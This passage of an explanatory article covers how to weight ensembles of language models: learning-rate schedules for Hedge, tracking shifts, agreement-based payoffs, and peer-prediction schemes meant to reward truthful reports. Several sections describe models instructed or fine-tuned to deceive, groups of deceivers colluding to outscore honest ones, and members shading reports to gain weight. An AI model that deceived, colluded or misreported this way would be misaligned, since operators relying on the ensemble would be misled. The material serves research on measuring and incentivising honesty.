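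$$-\frac{1}{\eta}\ln\sum_i w_{i,t}\,e^{-\eta\,\ell_{i,t}}$$

If such an answer exists at some fixed $\eta$, the regret is at most $\ln K/\eta$, which does not depend on $T$. The quadratic loss with averaged reports, from the last section, is one such case. *Online Evidence-Containment Prediction over Text Spans under Distinct Queries* (2026) obtains the same bound at $\eta = 1/2$ for outcomes anywhere between 0 and 1. Its proof does not extend to larger $\eta$ because concavity requires $2\eta(p-r)^2 \le 1$, and a report can miss the outcome by as much as 1.

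An operator who averages probabilities and scores them by the quadratic loss can keep $\eta$ fixed at 0.5, at least while the aim is to match the best single member. This fixed rate relies on the curvature of the loss, so an operator who picks one member's answer at random cannot use it, because the expected loss is then linear in the weights.

### When the length of the run is unknown

Few operators know how many tasks an ensemble will face. An old solution, the doubling trick, is to tune the rate for a short run, then restart with a rate tuned for a run twice as long, and keep doubling. In the version that Mourtada and Gaïffas analyse, the blocks begin at rounds 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. For three models over 1,000 rounds, the bounds for the blocks add up to about 55 points, compared with 23.4 when the length is known. Each restart also discards everything the program has learned, so at round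 512 model A's weight returns to one third despite its good work on the previous 511 tasks.

Letting the rate fall gradually avoids the restarts. With

$$\eta_t = 2\sqrt{\frac{\ln K}{t}}$$

the regret is at most $\sqrt{T\ln K}$ at every $T$ simultaneously, or 33 points for the three models after 1,000 rounds. The rate starts at 2.1 and is down to 0.21 by round 100 and 0.066 by round 1,000.

A falling rate requires a change to the update. The program has to compute each weight from the member's total payoff at the current rate. With equal starting weights, this amounts to

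$$w_{i,t+1} \propto w_{i,t}^{\,\eta_{t+1}/\eta_t}\,\exp(\eta_{t+1}\,u_{i,t})$$

Since $\eta_{t+1}/\eta_t$ is below 1, raising the old weights to this power pulls them slightly closer together before the new payoff is added. *Universal Individual-Sequence Prediction with a Primitive-Recursive Superpredictor* (2026) calls this re-tempering the weights, and notes that it preserves all the accumulated loss information, unlike a restart. A program that skipped this step and only multiplied the old weights by $\exp(\eta_t u_{i,t})$ would permanently give the first result 32 times as much influence as the thousandth.

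Mourtada and Gaïffas show that, for stable members, a falling rate does better than a constant rate tuned to a known number of rounds, even though the constant rate's bound is lower by a factor of $\sqrt 2$. In their easiest case, one member never loses anything and all the others lose 1 in every round. A constant rate tuned for $T$ rounds still has a regret that grows with $\sqrt T$, because a rate chosen for a long run is so small that Hedge needs many rounds to respond to even the most obvious difference. Similarly, in the running example with steady payoffs, the tuned constant rate has a regret of 11.8 points over 1,000 rounds and 117 over 100,000, while the falling rate has a regret of about 4.7 in both.

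They prove the general version for losses that are independent from round to round, with the best member ahead of every other by at least $\Delta$ on average. For three or more members, the falling rate then has an expected regret relative to that member of at most

$$\frac{4\ln K + 25}{\Delta}$$

which doesn't grow with $T$ at all. The constants are loose. With $\Delta = 0.1$ the formula gives 294 points for the three models, and it beats the worst-case bound of $\sqrt{T\ln K}$ only after about 79,000 tasks. But their simulations suggest that the advantage shows up much sooner. With ten members, one losing on 30 per cent of tasks, two on 40 per cent and seven on 50 per cent, the falling rate did about as well as follow-the-leader, and both the constant rate and the doubling trick did worse. Mourtada and Gaïffas recommend the falling rate even for runs of known length, and for an ensemble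 whose members are reasonably stable that seems right.

*Learning Safely Without Knowing the World* (2026) calls their analysis a landmark, but notes that plain Hedge offers no explicit guarantee relative to a chosen baseline. An operator who mainly wants the ensemble to do no worse than a model they already trust might care more about such a guarantee than about regret against the best member.

Another weakness of the falling rate is that it does not adapt to how noisy the payoffs are. If one of two members always loses exactly 0.01 more than the other, follow-the-leader can identify the better member after one round and never errs after that. With the falling rate, the better member takes about 31,000 rounds to reach 95 per cent of the weight, and the regret comes to nearly 60 points.

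### Rates that follow the data

A program can do better by measuring how difficult the data have been so far. The regret bound charges the worst-case amount, $\eta/8$, for every round. The actual amount, which de Rooij and colleagues call the mixability gap, is

$$\delta_t = \sum_i w_{i,t}\,\ell_{i,t} + \frac{1}{\eta_t}\ln\sum_i w_{i,t}\,e^{-\eta_t\,\ell_{i,t}}$$

In the first round of the running example with $\eta = 0.5$, the gap is 0.009, while the proof allows up to 0.0625. The gap is small when the members' losses are close together or when one member already has nearly all the weight.

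The program can compute $\delta_t$ after every round. AdaHedge, the method that de Rooij and colleagues propose, sets the next learning rate to

$$\eta_t = \frac{\ln K}{\delta_1 + \dots + \delta_{t-1}}$$

This balances the two parts of the regret, as the tuned constant rate does, but uses the measured gaps instead of their upper limit. In the first round the sum is zero and the rate is infinite, but the weights are equal because there are no results yet. With the losses of the running example and a member picked at random, the first gap is 0.19, the mean loss of 0.23 minus A's loss of 0.04. The second round's rate is therefore 5.8, and A's weight rises from one third to 0.64 after one task. If the data are difficult, the gaps add up and the rate falls.

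AdaHedge needs neither the length of the run nor the range of the payoffs. Multiplying all losses by 100 multiplies the gaps by 100 and divides the rate by 100, so the weights do not change. Its regret, for losses between 0 and 1, is at most

$$2\sqrt{\frac{L^*(T-L^*)}{T}\ln K} + \frac{16}{3}\ln K + 2$$

where $L^*$ is the best member's total loss. If A loses 200 points over 1,000 tasks this gives 34, no better than the simple falling rate. If A lost only 10, it would give 14. An earlier version, in *Adaptive Hedge* (2011), halved the rate from one segment to the next, and *Follow the Leader If You Can* replaced those steps with the smooth formula above.

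AdaHedge's weak point is what de Rooij and colleagues call a nasty feedback loop. A few difficult early rounds lower the learning rate. The lower rate evens out the weights, making later gaps larger than they would otherwise be, and these lower the rate again. They tested this on four artificial sequences of 1,000 rounds with two members. In every round after the first, one member lost 1 and the other lost 0, in an order that kept the better member's lead close to a chosen curve.

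| Better member's lead after $t$ rounds | Follow-the-leader | AdaHedge |
|---|---|---|
| Around 0, with constant changes of leader | Regret of about 500 | Acceptable |
| Around 1.5, never overtaken | Regret of 0.5 | Close to its worst-case bound |
| About $t^{0.4}$ (16 points at the end) | Very small regret | Substantial regret, still growing |
| About $t^{0.6}$ (64 points at the end) | Very small regret | Small and bounded |

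The first two sequences both alternate and differ only in the opening rounds, yet the best learning rate is the lowest possible for one and the highest possible for the other. A program can't determine from the start of such a sequence which one it is in.

De Rooij and colleagues respond with FlipFlop, which switches between follow-the-leader and AdaHedge depending on which has accumulated the larger gap. Its regret is at most 5.64 times follow-the-leader's regret, plus 4.64, and it also keeps a worst-case bound of order $\sqrt T$. The second bound is too loose to be useful in a short run, because for three models the terms that don't depend on $T$ already add up to about 55 points.

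Higher learning rates than the theory recommends seem to work better in practice. De Rooij and colleagues cite *Forecasting electricity consumption by aggregating specialized experts*, which found the same and adjusted the rate over time. Its method worked well there but has no theoretical guarantee. Constant, falling and AdaHedge rates are all still in use. *From Many Models, One* (2025) applies all three to an ensemble of macroeconomic forecasting models.

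Recent theory tries to remove the learning rate altogether. Freund, Harvey and colleagues (2026), in *A second order regret bound for NormalHedge*, analyse a rule that weights members by their lead over the ensemble itself. If $x$ is the amount by which a member's total loss is below the ensemble's, and $\tau$ is an internal clock that runs faster when the losses vary more, then the weight is proportional to

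$$x\,e^{x^2/(2\tau)}$$

for positive $x$ and zero otherwise. A member that trails the ensemble gets no weight until it catches up. Freund and colleagues show that the function behind this rule is what one gets by averaging the corresponding function for exponential weights over all learning rates, with none preferred. The regret then depends on the variance of the losses instead of the number of rounds, and the guarantee also covers comparison with, say, the top tenth of the members, which suits large ensembles with many good ones.

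This answers a relaxed form of a question Freund posed in 2016. The guarantee is so far of little practical use for a small ensemble, because with three members and losses in [0,1], its constants put the bound above 200 points before any variance has accumulated. Rules of this family may still work well, since an older version did so in three of the four experiments by de Rooij and colleagues.

### When the best member changes

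All these methods are designed to find the one member that performs best over the whole run. But suppliers update their models and the mix of tasks shifts, so a member's past record can stop reflecting its current performance. Suppose that A and B swap averages after 500 rounds. Under Hedge with any constant learning rate, A has a 50-point lead by then, and B needs another 500 rounds to catch up.

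Discounting gradually reduces the influence of old results. Before each update, the program multiplies every member's total payoff by a factor $\gamma$ slightly below 1. With $\gamma = 0.98$, the totals mainly reflect roughly the last 50 rounds. If A steadily outscores B by 0.1 per round, its total lead levels off at 5 points, which gives A about 92 per cent of the weight at $\eta = 0.5$. After the swap, B overtakes A in 35 rounds instead of 500. The drawback is that the weights never settle fully and are always affected by noise in the last few dozen tasks.

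Fixed share takes a different route to the same end. Herbster and Warmuth (1998), in *Tracking the Best Expert*, wanted to compete with the best way of cutting the run into segments and assigning one member to each. After the usual exponential update, every member gives a fraction $\alpha$ of its weight to the others in equal parts:

$$w_{i,t+1} = (1-\alpha)\,\hat w_{i,t} + \frac{\alpha}{K-1}\,(1-\hat w_{i,t})$$

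where $\hat w_{i,t}$ is the normalised weight that Hedge would have given. A member with no weight at all would receive $\alpha/(K-1)$, so for any reasonably small $\alpha$ no weight can fall below that floor. With three members and $\alpha = 0.01$ the floor is half a per cent, and a member that has been useless for 10,000 rounds can come back about as fast as one that has been useless for 500.

In the running example with $\alpha = 0.01$ and $\eta = 0.5$, A levels off at 87 per cent of the weight, B at 9 per cent and C at 3 per cent. After the swap, B overtakes A in 35 rounds, as it does with discounting. The two methods differ more in how much weight they leave a member that has long performed badly. Fixed share keeps C well above the floor because it moves some of A's weight to C in every round, whereas discounting leaves C with about 0.05 per cent.

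The guarantee for fixed share is surprisingly strong. For the logarithmic loss, Adamskiy (2014), in *A Closer Look at Adaptive Regret*, gives the regret against the best sequence of members with $m$ segments as at most

$$\ln K + (m-1)\ln\frac{K-1}{\alpha} - (T-m)\ln(1-\alpha)$$

For three models, 1,000 rounds and one switch, this comes to 9.7 points at $\alpha = 0.001$ and 16.4 at $\alpha = 0.01$. Running Bayes' rule over all 5,994 possible sequences with one switch, with each sequence as a member, would limit the regret to at most $\ln 5994 = 8.7$. At $\alpha = 0.001$, fixed share gets within about a point of that while storing only three weights. Adamskiy also reports that two other approaches, one of which restarts existing algorithms and combines their predictions, turned out to be fixed share in a different form.

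The operator still has to choose $\alpha$, and the best value is roughly the number of switches divided by the number of rounds, which nobody knows beforehand. Bousquet, in *A Note on Parameter Tuning for On-line Shifting Algorithms*, tunes it automatically, using memory that grows with the number of members times the number of rounds. An ensemble of a few language models needs trivial storage for this.

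## Payoffs without known answers

The results so far assume that the right answer becomes known after each task, but often it doesn't. When an ensemble summarises documents or answers open research questions, there may never be an outcome to score reports against, and even a proper scoring rule needs one. The obvious substitute is to reward each member for agreeing with the others.

### Paying for agreement

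Suppose the three models of the running example face yes-or-no questions whose answers never arrive. The program adopts the answer with more total weight behind it, then gives a payoff of 1 to every model that matched this answer and 0 to the rest. On a run of questions, A is right and B and C make the same mistake. In the first round B and C hold two thirds of the weight, so their answer wins and A earns nothing. The update lowers A's weight, which makes the same result more certain in the next round. After $n$ rounds A's weight is

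$$\frac{1}{1 + 2e^{\eta n}}$$

At $\eta = 0.5$ it falls from one third to 0.34 per cent in ten rounds.

The regret bound still holds because it covers any sequence of payoffs, including one that the weights helped to produce. If the program picks one model at random by weight, its regret over these ten rounds is 0.98 points, well within the bound of 2.8. But the "best member" is now whichever one agreed most often with the weighted majority. B and C agreed with it every time and were always wrong, so the guarantee does not cover whether the answers are true.

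A higher learning rate speeds up the lock-in.

| Learning rate | A's weight after 1 round | After 5 rounds | After 10 rounds | Lead that gives one model control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 31% | 23% | 16% | 7 points |
| 0.5 | 23% | 3.9% | 0.34% | 2 points |
| 2 | 6.3% | 0.002% | under 0.001% | 1 point |

The last column concerns a problem that can arise even without a shared error. Once a model holds more than half the weight, the weighted majority is whatever that model answers, so it earns 1 in every round and no other model can gain on it. The column gives the lead a model needs to reach this point when the other two have equal weights. At $\eta = 2$, two tasks are enough. If B disagrees with the other two models on the first and C disagrees on the second, A holds more than half the weight from then on. At $\eta = 0.1$, a few such coincidences would not give A a majority.

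Language models share errors often enough for the loop to matter. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models which missed the same question chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models got 84.3 per cent of the questions right, against 90.5 per cent for the best single model, even though at least one model was right on 98.4 per cent of them. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with the usual 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. Choosing more accurate models may not help, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that their errors were more correlated.

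Researchers have observed the same feedback loop during training, with the possible answers of one model competing instead of the members of an ensemble. Some methods train a language model without an answer key by sampling many answers to each question and rewarding those that match the most common one. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that such a reward drives the probability of the initially most likely answer to 1, whether or not that answer is right. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows this happening to a small Qwen model on competition mathematics. The share of samples that gave the most common answer rose towards 100 per cent, although that answer was nearly always wrong, and the model's validation accuracy fell to zero.

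*Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026) reports that these methods often help early in training and collapse later. They help where the majority is already right, but *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that false majorities become much more common as questions get harder. So agreement is least reliable on the tasks where an operator most needs help. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) lists several safeguards, including one that intervenes when correct answers start to disappear from the vote, but notes that the reward still depends on the model's own answers.

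### Paying for informative reports

Some methods without answer keys estimate each model's accuracy from the pattern of agreement among models, as *A Jury, Not an Electorate* (2026) does by expectation-maximisation. Peer prediction instead changes the payoff, rewarding a model for how much its reports reveal about the other models' reports rather than for how often they match.

The original method, which Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser published in 2005, required the operator to know beforehand how the members' answers were related, as Kong explains in *Dominantly Truthful Multi-task Peer Prediction with a Constant Number of Tasks* (2019). Later methods removed this requirement but needed unlimited numbers of participants or tasks for their full guarantees. Kong's rule needs only two members and $2C$ tasks for questions with $C$ options, or four tasks for yes-or-no questions.

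The rule takes two members and splits their tasks into two groups. For each group, the program counts how often the pair reported yes and yes ($n_{yy}$), yes and no ($n_{yn}$), and so on. It puts the counts in a two-by-two table $M$ and computes the determinant

$$\det M = n_{yy}\,n_{nn} - n_{yn}\,n_{ny}$$

The pair's payment is the product of the two determinants, and a member's total is the sum of its payments with every partner. Suppose two members judge eight tasks in two groups of four, and in each group they both say yes to the same two tasks and no to the other two. Each determinant is 4, so the payment is 16. If one member instead says yes to all eight tasks and the other says yes to seven, they agree on seven tasks, but each table has an empty row, so both determinants and the payment are zero.

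If each member treats every task in the same way, the expected payment is proportional to the square of the determinant of the pair's joint probabilities. Adding noise to a report or hiding information cannot increase this quantity, so a member maximises its expected payment by reporting its judgement, whatever the others do. Kong calls such a rule dominantly truthful.

The one exception is a member that always reports the opposite of its judgement. This reverses the sign of both determinants and leaves their product unchanged, so the member receives the same payoff as an honest one. An operator who turned these payoffs into reputations would need another way to detect it.

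### Peer Elicitation Games

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing Truthful Language Models via Peer Elicitation Games*, apply Kong's rule to language models. One model, the generator, answers questions. Three others, the discriminators, judge the answers. A round goes as follows:

1. The generator receives a question, along with an instruction to answer it correctly or incorrectly, and responds.
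2. Each discriminator independently reports whether the response is correct.
3. The program applies Kong's rule to every pair of discriminators over a batch of tasks.
4. Each discriminator shifts its probabilities towards the reports that raise its payment.
5. The majority vote of the discriminators becomes the label for the response. The generator earns a reward if the label matches its instruction.

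Step 4 uses mirror descent. If $\pi(v)$ is the probability that a discriminator gives report $v$ on a particular response, and $u$ is its expected payment, the update is

$$\pi_{\text{new}}(v) \propto \pi_{\text{old}}(v)\,\exp\!\left(\eta\,\frac{\partial u}{\partial \pi(v)}\right)$$

This has the same form as Hedge, but it reweights the possible reports of one discriminator. All discriminators keep an equal share of the vote throughout. Peer Elicitation Games is therefore not a reputation system, though its payments could serve as input to one, and Chen and colleagues mention reputation as a possible addition.

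Their truthfulness claim requires at least two discriminators and four tasks, plus three assumptions. The tasks in a batch must be statistically alike. Each discriminator must use one fixed strategy for turning judgements into reports. Among tasks with the same right answer, the discriminators' judgements must be independent of one another.

Chen and colleagues defend the independence assumption by saying that the models run separately, but two models trained on similar data can make the same mistake without communicating. In their experiments, two of the three discriminators were Qwen-based models, and one of these was the same model as the generator. Kong's theorem allows any correlation between judgements, so the incentive to report honestly doesn't depend on this assumption. But the majority vote can still be wrong if most of the models honestly make the same mistake.

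They also prove that regret grows no faster than $\sqrt T$ and that the discriminators' policies converge to a unique truthful equilibrium. Both proofs rely on conditions justified only for policies close to truthful ones. Reversing every report gives the same payoff as reporting honestly, so the equilibrium can be unique only among policies close to truthful ones.

The experiments used models with about 7 billion parameters, batches of eight tasks, ten updates and $\eta = 0.1$. The benchmarks were school science questions (ARC), general knowledge (MMLU) and graduate-level science (GPQA). The table gives accuracy in per cent.

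| Benchmark | Strongest rival method | Best discriminator before the updates | Majority vote after the updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy | 88.6 | 90.4 | 91.8 |
| ARC-Challenge | 78.0 | 82.9 | 87.0 |
| MMLU | 60.0 | 62.7 | 70.7 |
| GPQA | 18.1 | 17.4 | 22.5 |

Chen and colleagues report an improvement of more than 10 per cent on ARC-Challenge and MMLU over rival methods that also use majority votes. The gains over using only the best discriminator range from 1 to 8 points across the four benchmarks. The GPQA result is still below the 25 per cent expected from guessing among four options.

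The weaker discriminators improved most, from 42 and 46 per cent to about 69 on MMLU, while the strongest rose from 63 to 68. Chen and colleagues also varied the batch size from 4 to 15. Accuracy on the harder benchmarks fell slightly as batches grew, perhaps because the questions in larger batches are less alike.

The sample of eight ARC-Challenge questions includes two that all three discriminators initially got wrong. After the updates, all three got one of these right, but on the other, two still endorsed the wrong answer and outvoted the third.

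### Predicting one answer from another

Kong's rule needs answers that a program can sort into a few categories. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, extend peer prediction to free text. The models that answer are the participants, and a separate language model, often a much smaller one, acts as the expert. To score participant $s$, the expert estimates the probability of another participant's exact answer, $A_t$, once after reading $A_s$ and once without it. The score is

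$$\log \Pr(A_t \mid A_s) - \log \Pr(A_t)$$

added up over the other participants and, if there are several, over the experts. If reading A's answer raises the probability of B's answer from 0.2 to 0.5, A earns 0.92. If it lowers the probability to 0.1, A loses 0.69. Answers that everyone was going to give anyway earn almost nothing: if the expert already put B's answer at 0.95, A can gain at most 0.05.

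When everyone is honest, the expected score is the mutual information between the two answers, which is the average amount that one reveals about the other. A participant that changes its answer by some fixed rule cannot add information about what the others will say, so if the others are honest, it does best by being honest too. This makes honesty a Nash equilibrium, which is weaker than dominance because it depends on what the others do. Qiu and colleagues show that no other equilibrium pays any participant more.

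The theorem assumes that all participants and experts hold the same prior over combinations of answers. A second theorem drops this assumption if there are enough participants and experts with priors from the same population. The formula for how many are needed includes two constants, which bound how strongly answers can be related and how far priors can differ. If these constants add up to 2, with four possible answers, a tolerance of 0.1 and 95 per cent confidence, the formula requires about 1,470 participants and as many experts, so for a small ensemble the experiments are better evidence than this theorem.

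In the training experiment, Qiu and colleagues first fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 50,000 deceptive answers, which lowered its accuracy. They then trained it on 120,000 pairs of answers to prefer the one with the higher peer prediction score. The expert had only 135 million parameters, and one of the four participants had instructions to deceive. The training recovered most of the lost accuracy and worked better than training on quality ratings from a language model judge, even one with 7 billion parameters.

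Qiu and colleagues also tested how well the scores separate honest participants from deceptive ones, using questions drawn from a pool of about 37,000 in 85 fields. Peer prediction improved as the participants grew larger relative to the expert, and it still worked when they were over 100 times its size. An ordinary judge did worse than random guessing against deceptive models 5 to 20 times its size. They suggest that a weak expert, unlike a strong one, can't work out the answer alone and depends on what it has just read, so a misleading answer harms its prediction more and receives a lower score.

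That makes the choice of expert critical. In a test of whether scores track correctness, the correlation was 0.10 with the smallest expert, 0.19 with a 0.5-billion-parameter expert and −0.16 with a 7-billion-parameter expert. A 7-billion-parameter judge reached 0.24. Qiu and colleagues reply that correlations with a right-or-wrong variable are always low, and that averaging by field gives 0.50 overall and more than 0.75 in mathematics, physics and biology. This explains the small values but not the negative ones. In general knowledge, even the averaged correlation was −0.56. Their advice to test candidate experts on tasks with known answers seems essential.

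### Shared errors and collusion

Peer prediction gives a member a reason to report its judgement, even when that judgement is a misconception. Suppose that half the right answers are yes, that A is always right, and that B and C are both wrong on the same 20 per cent of tasks and right on the rest. For Qiu and colleagues' score, assume an expert that knows these probabilities exactly. If all three models report honestly, their expected payoffs are as follows.

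| Payoff | A | B and C, each |
|---|---|---|
| Matching the weighted majority, per task | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| Kong's rule, per batch of eight tasks | 6.5 | 12.2 |
| Qiu and colleagues' score, per task | 0.39 | 0.89 |

All three methods give the best model the lowest payoff. With Kong's payoffs rescaled to between 0 and 1 and $\eta = 0.5$, A's weight would fall below 1 per cent after about 87 batches. With payoffs for agreement, that would take about 40 tasks. So peer prediction slows the loop here but does not reverse it.

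This result may be weaker when members report in free text. Qiu and colleagues point out that someone who solves a tricky problem can often guess where others will go wrong, so an expert that reads A's reasoning may be able to predict the mistake B and C make. But if A itself recognises the popular mistake and can only report yes or no, it would earn more by repeating that mistake. In that case, A's report can't express everything it believes. Frongillo (2026) notes in *Joint-task truthfulness of the DMI mechanism* that Kong's rule is generally not truthful when members must round finer-grained signals to a few options, as a language model does when it holds a probability and reports a single word.

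Members can earn even more by coordinating. Frongillo considers two members that always report yes, no, yes, no on a batch of four tasks, whatever the questions are. Each earns 1 with certainty, while each of two honest members that always reach the same judgement has an expected payoff of only 1/4. An honest member paired with one that follows the pattern has an expected payoff of zero. This pattern violates the assumption that each member uses the same strategy on every task. Frongillo proves that if all the other members satisfy this assumption, honesty remains optimal even for a member that sees the whole batch before reporting.

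An operator can block such patterns by sending each member the tasks separately and in random order, but members can still base their reports on a surface feature of the question, such as its first letter. Kong mentions this as a known problem. Under Kong's rule, two members who are each right 80 per cent of the time, with independent errors, would earn nearly eight times as much by both following a feature that half the questions have as by reporting honestly. Chen and colleagues say that their method discourages collusion, but their main experiments include no colluding discriminators.

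Qiu and colleagues tested groups of deceivers, using four copies of one Llama model with different instructions. With a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model as the expert, a lone deceiver scored below the honest participants, but when two or three of the four deceived, the deceivers scored higher. With a much smaller expert, honest participants still outscored two deceivers, and the results against three were mixed. Even when three participants deceived, a deceiver would on the whole have raised its own score by switching to honesty, which is the comparison that matters for training. Reputation, however, depends on who scores higher in the same round, and a majority of deceivers can win that comparison.

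Qiu and colleagues anticipated the objection that their score just rewards resemblance to an honest majority. They ran further tests with participants from different model families and with equal numbers of honest and deceptive participants, and small experts again did better than large ones. They acknowledge that their theorems cover only a participant deceiving alone, and they leave collusion to future research.

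*Incentive-Aligned Multi-Source LLM Summaries* probably comes closest to a reputation built on peer prediction. Its method splits a draft summary into separate claims, finds each source's position on every claim, and scores the sources with a version of peer prediction. It then removes unreliable sources before rewriting the summary. Removal is harsher than an exponential update, and a group of sources that share an error could cause a correct source to be removed.

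A few known answers help more than a cleverer reward rule. If outcomes start to arrive after the ten rounds of rewarding agreement described above, A needs 12 consecutive rounds in which it is right and B and C are wrong to regain more than half the weight. If the operator checks only one task in ten and keeps rewarding agreement on the others, A never recovers, because B and C each gain nine points for every one A gains. Updating the weights only on checked tasks works better. Starting from equal weights, two checked tasks on which only A is right then give it 58 per cent of the weight at $\eta = 0.5$, and the unchecked tasks cannot reduce that share.

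## Misreporting to gain weight in the next round

When answers arrive, the program can score members with a proper scoring rule, but a member may still gain weight by misreporting, because the update rule determines how scores become weights. Members here are assumed to be myopic, meaning they ignore every round after the next.

### Members that want raw weight

In Roughgarden and Schrijvers's model, members want to maximize their raw weight. Each update multiplies a member's weight by a factor that depends only on that member's report and the outcome. Because the member cannot change its current weight, it chooses the report with the highest expected factor. Truthful reporting is therefore optimal exactly when the factor is a proper scoring rule.

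The linear factor with quadratic loss, $1 - \eta(p-r)^2$, meets this condition. The exponential factor does not, even with the same loss, as Mortazavi, Lin and Mehta (2024), in *On the price of exact truthfulness in incentive-compatible online learning*, point out. At $\eta = 0.5$, a member that believes 0.7 expects a factor of

$$0.7\,e^{-0.5(1-p)^2} + 0.3\,e^{-0.5p^2}$$

which is highest at a report of about 0.75. The exponential is a convex function of the loss, so its average rises when the loss varies more, and a more extreme report makes the loss more variable. The gain is small, since the expected factor rises only from 0.9040 to 0.9049.

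Absolute loss distorts reports far more. The expected factor for a member with belief $b$ is

$$1 - \eta\bigl[b(1-p) + (1-b)p\bigr] = 1 - \eta b + \eta p\,(2b-1)$$

This is linear in $p$, so the best report is always 0 or 1. A member that believes the probability of yes is 0.49 reports 0. Roughgarden and Schrijvers pair it with a second member that is certain the answer is yes. The average belief is then 0.745, but the average report is 0.5, which favors neither answer.

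Bayes' rule multiplies each member's weight by the probability that member gave to the actual result. This probability equals $1 - |p-r|$, which is the absolute-loss factor with $\eta = 1$, so the two rules have the same effect on members that report to maximize their raw weight.

Operators have reasons to care about absolute loss. If a program must answer yes or no and answers yes with probability $q$, its chance of being wrong is $|q-r|$. FiveThirtyEight also rated pollsters mainly by absolute error.

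### Why honesty has a price under absolute loss

An operator who wants a low absolute loss could still update the weights with a proper score, such as the quadratic one, to keep members honest. Roughgarden and Schrijvers prove that the ensemble's regret per task then need not shrink to zero. Their argument uses three honest members, and the quadratic score gives a simple version of it:

1. For 800 rounds the outcome alternates between yes and no. Member F always reports 0.5, G always reports 0 and H always reports 1.
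2. Each of them has a total absolute loss of 400. But F's total quadratic loss is only 200, while G and H have 400 each, so F gains weight on both.
3. For the next 100 rounds the answer is always no. F now reports 1, G reports 0 and H reports 0.5.
4. F's quadratic loss rises to 300, still below G's 400, so F outweighs G to the end and the joint answer leans towards yes in all 100 rounds.

G finishes with an absolute loss of 400, while the ensemble loses at least 0.5 in every round and finishes with at least 450. Scaling up the pattern keeps the ratio of the ensemble's loss to G's at 1.125 or more, however long the run and however small the learning rate. This happens because a report of 0.5 scores better than an even mix of right and wrong extreme reports under any strictly proper score that is symmetric between yes and no, but the two have the same absolute loss.

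Dropping the proper score doesn't solve the problem, because members then round their reports and the program loses information it needs. For long runs, the table shows the ratio of the ensemble's worst-case total loss to the loss of the best member's beliefs.

| Joint answer | Payoff used in the update | Members | Loss ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or no, by weighted majority | Absolute loss | Honest | At most 2 |
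| Yes or no, by weighted majority | Absolute loss | Self-interested | At least 4 |
| Yes or no, by weighted majority | Spherical score | Self-interested, so honest | 2.2 to 3.41 |
| Probability | Absolute loss | Honest | 1 |
| Probability | Quadratic score | Self-interested, so honest | 1.125 to 2.62 |

The spherical score, another proper rule, divides the probability given to the actual result by $\sqrt{p^2 + (1-p)^2}$. The upper limit of 2.62 applies to a version that also rounds the joint answer to 0 or 1 when it is within 0.382 of either.

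The general theorem requires that each member's factor depend only on that member's report and the outcome, and that the program base its answer on the weighted total of the reports. The update must also be truthful or give each belief a single best report. If it is not truthful, the best report must either change continuously with the belief or fail to rise somewhere as the belief rises, as happens when members round to 0 or 1. These conditions cover Hedge and the linear rule, including versions with a falling learning rate. They exclude updates that compare members with one another, so such an update might still achieve vanishing regret under absolute loss.

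The worst case also seems far from typical. Roughgarden and Schrijvers simulated ten members that switched at random between well-informed and misinformed states. With truthful updates, the ensemble's loss was about 1.02 times the best member's after 10,000 rounds and 1.003 times after 200,000, and the choice among truthful scores made little difference. With the standard absolute-loss update and members that rounded their reports, the ratio was still 1.14 after 200,000 rounds.

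### Why normalising breaks honesty

Members that want a larger share of the total weight can gain by misreporting, even under the linear rule with quadratic loss. Freeman and colleagues show this with a one-round example in which three members start with equal weights, two report 0, and the third believes the probability is 0.5.

Under the exponential rule with $\eta = 0.5$, the third member's new weight is

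$$\frac{e^{-0.5(1-p)^2}}{e^{-0.5(1-p)^2} + 2e^{-0.5}} \;\text{ if the answer is yes,}\qquad \frac{e^{-0.5p^2}}{e^{-0.5p^2} + 2} \;\text{ if it is no.}$$

| Report | Weight if yes | Weight if no | Expected weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.500 (honest) | 0.4211 | 0.3062 | 0.36364 |
| 0.537 (best) | 0.4255 | 0.3021 | 0.36379 |
| 0.600 | 0.4321 | 0.2946 | 0.36337 |

The best report is about 0.54, for a gain of 0.00014 in expected weight. Under the linear rule it is about 0.53.

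The misreporting arises because the denominator depends on the outcome. If the answer is yes, both rivals are completely wrong and their combined raw weight falls from 2 to 1.21. If it is no, their combined weight stays at 2. A given increase in the third member's raw weight therefore raises its share more when the answer is yes, so the member shifts its report towards yes. Normalisation is the only cause in this example, because a member whose belief is exactly 0.5 would report honestly under the exponential rule if it were maximising its raw weight.

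The direction of the shading depends on how much weight the member has. If all the rivals report $q$, and a member with weight $w$ believes $b$, its best report under the exponential rule is approximately

$$p \approx b + 2\eta\,b(1-b)(1-2w)(b-q)$$

A member with less than half the weight exaggerates its disagreement with the rivals, and a member with more than half moves towards them. If the third member already had 80 per cent of the weight, its best report would be about 0.43 instead of 0.54. A member's weight responds most to its performance when that weight is close to one half. When the rivals fail, a small member's weight moves closer to one half and a dominant member's moves further away, so accuracy in that case has more effect on the small member's weight and less on the dominant member's.

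Freeman and colleagues give two reasons to prevent misreporting even when the gains are this small. Misreports can make the joint answer worse, and members have to spend effort working out the best report from the details of the algorithm and the likely reports of others. If the members are models, training them to gain weight could find the best report automatically, though a gain of 0.00014 would probably be hard to detect in noisy training data.

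### The Weighted-Score Update

To remove the incentive, Freeman and colleagues treat weights as money. They start from weighted-score wagering, a betting scheme that Nicolas Lambert and colleagues proposed in 2008. Every member stakes an amount $w_i$, and the stakes add up to one. After the outcome, member $i$ receives

$$w_i\Bigl(1 - \ell_i + \sum_j w_j\,\ell_j\Bigr)$$

A member makes a profit if its loss is below the stake-weighted average loss. The payments always add up to the stakes, so the operator neither gains nor loses.

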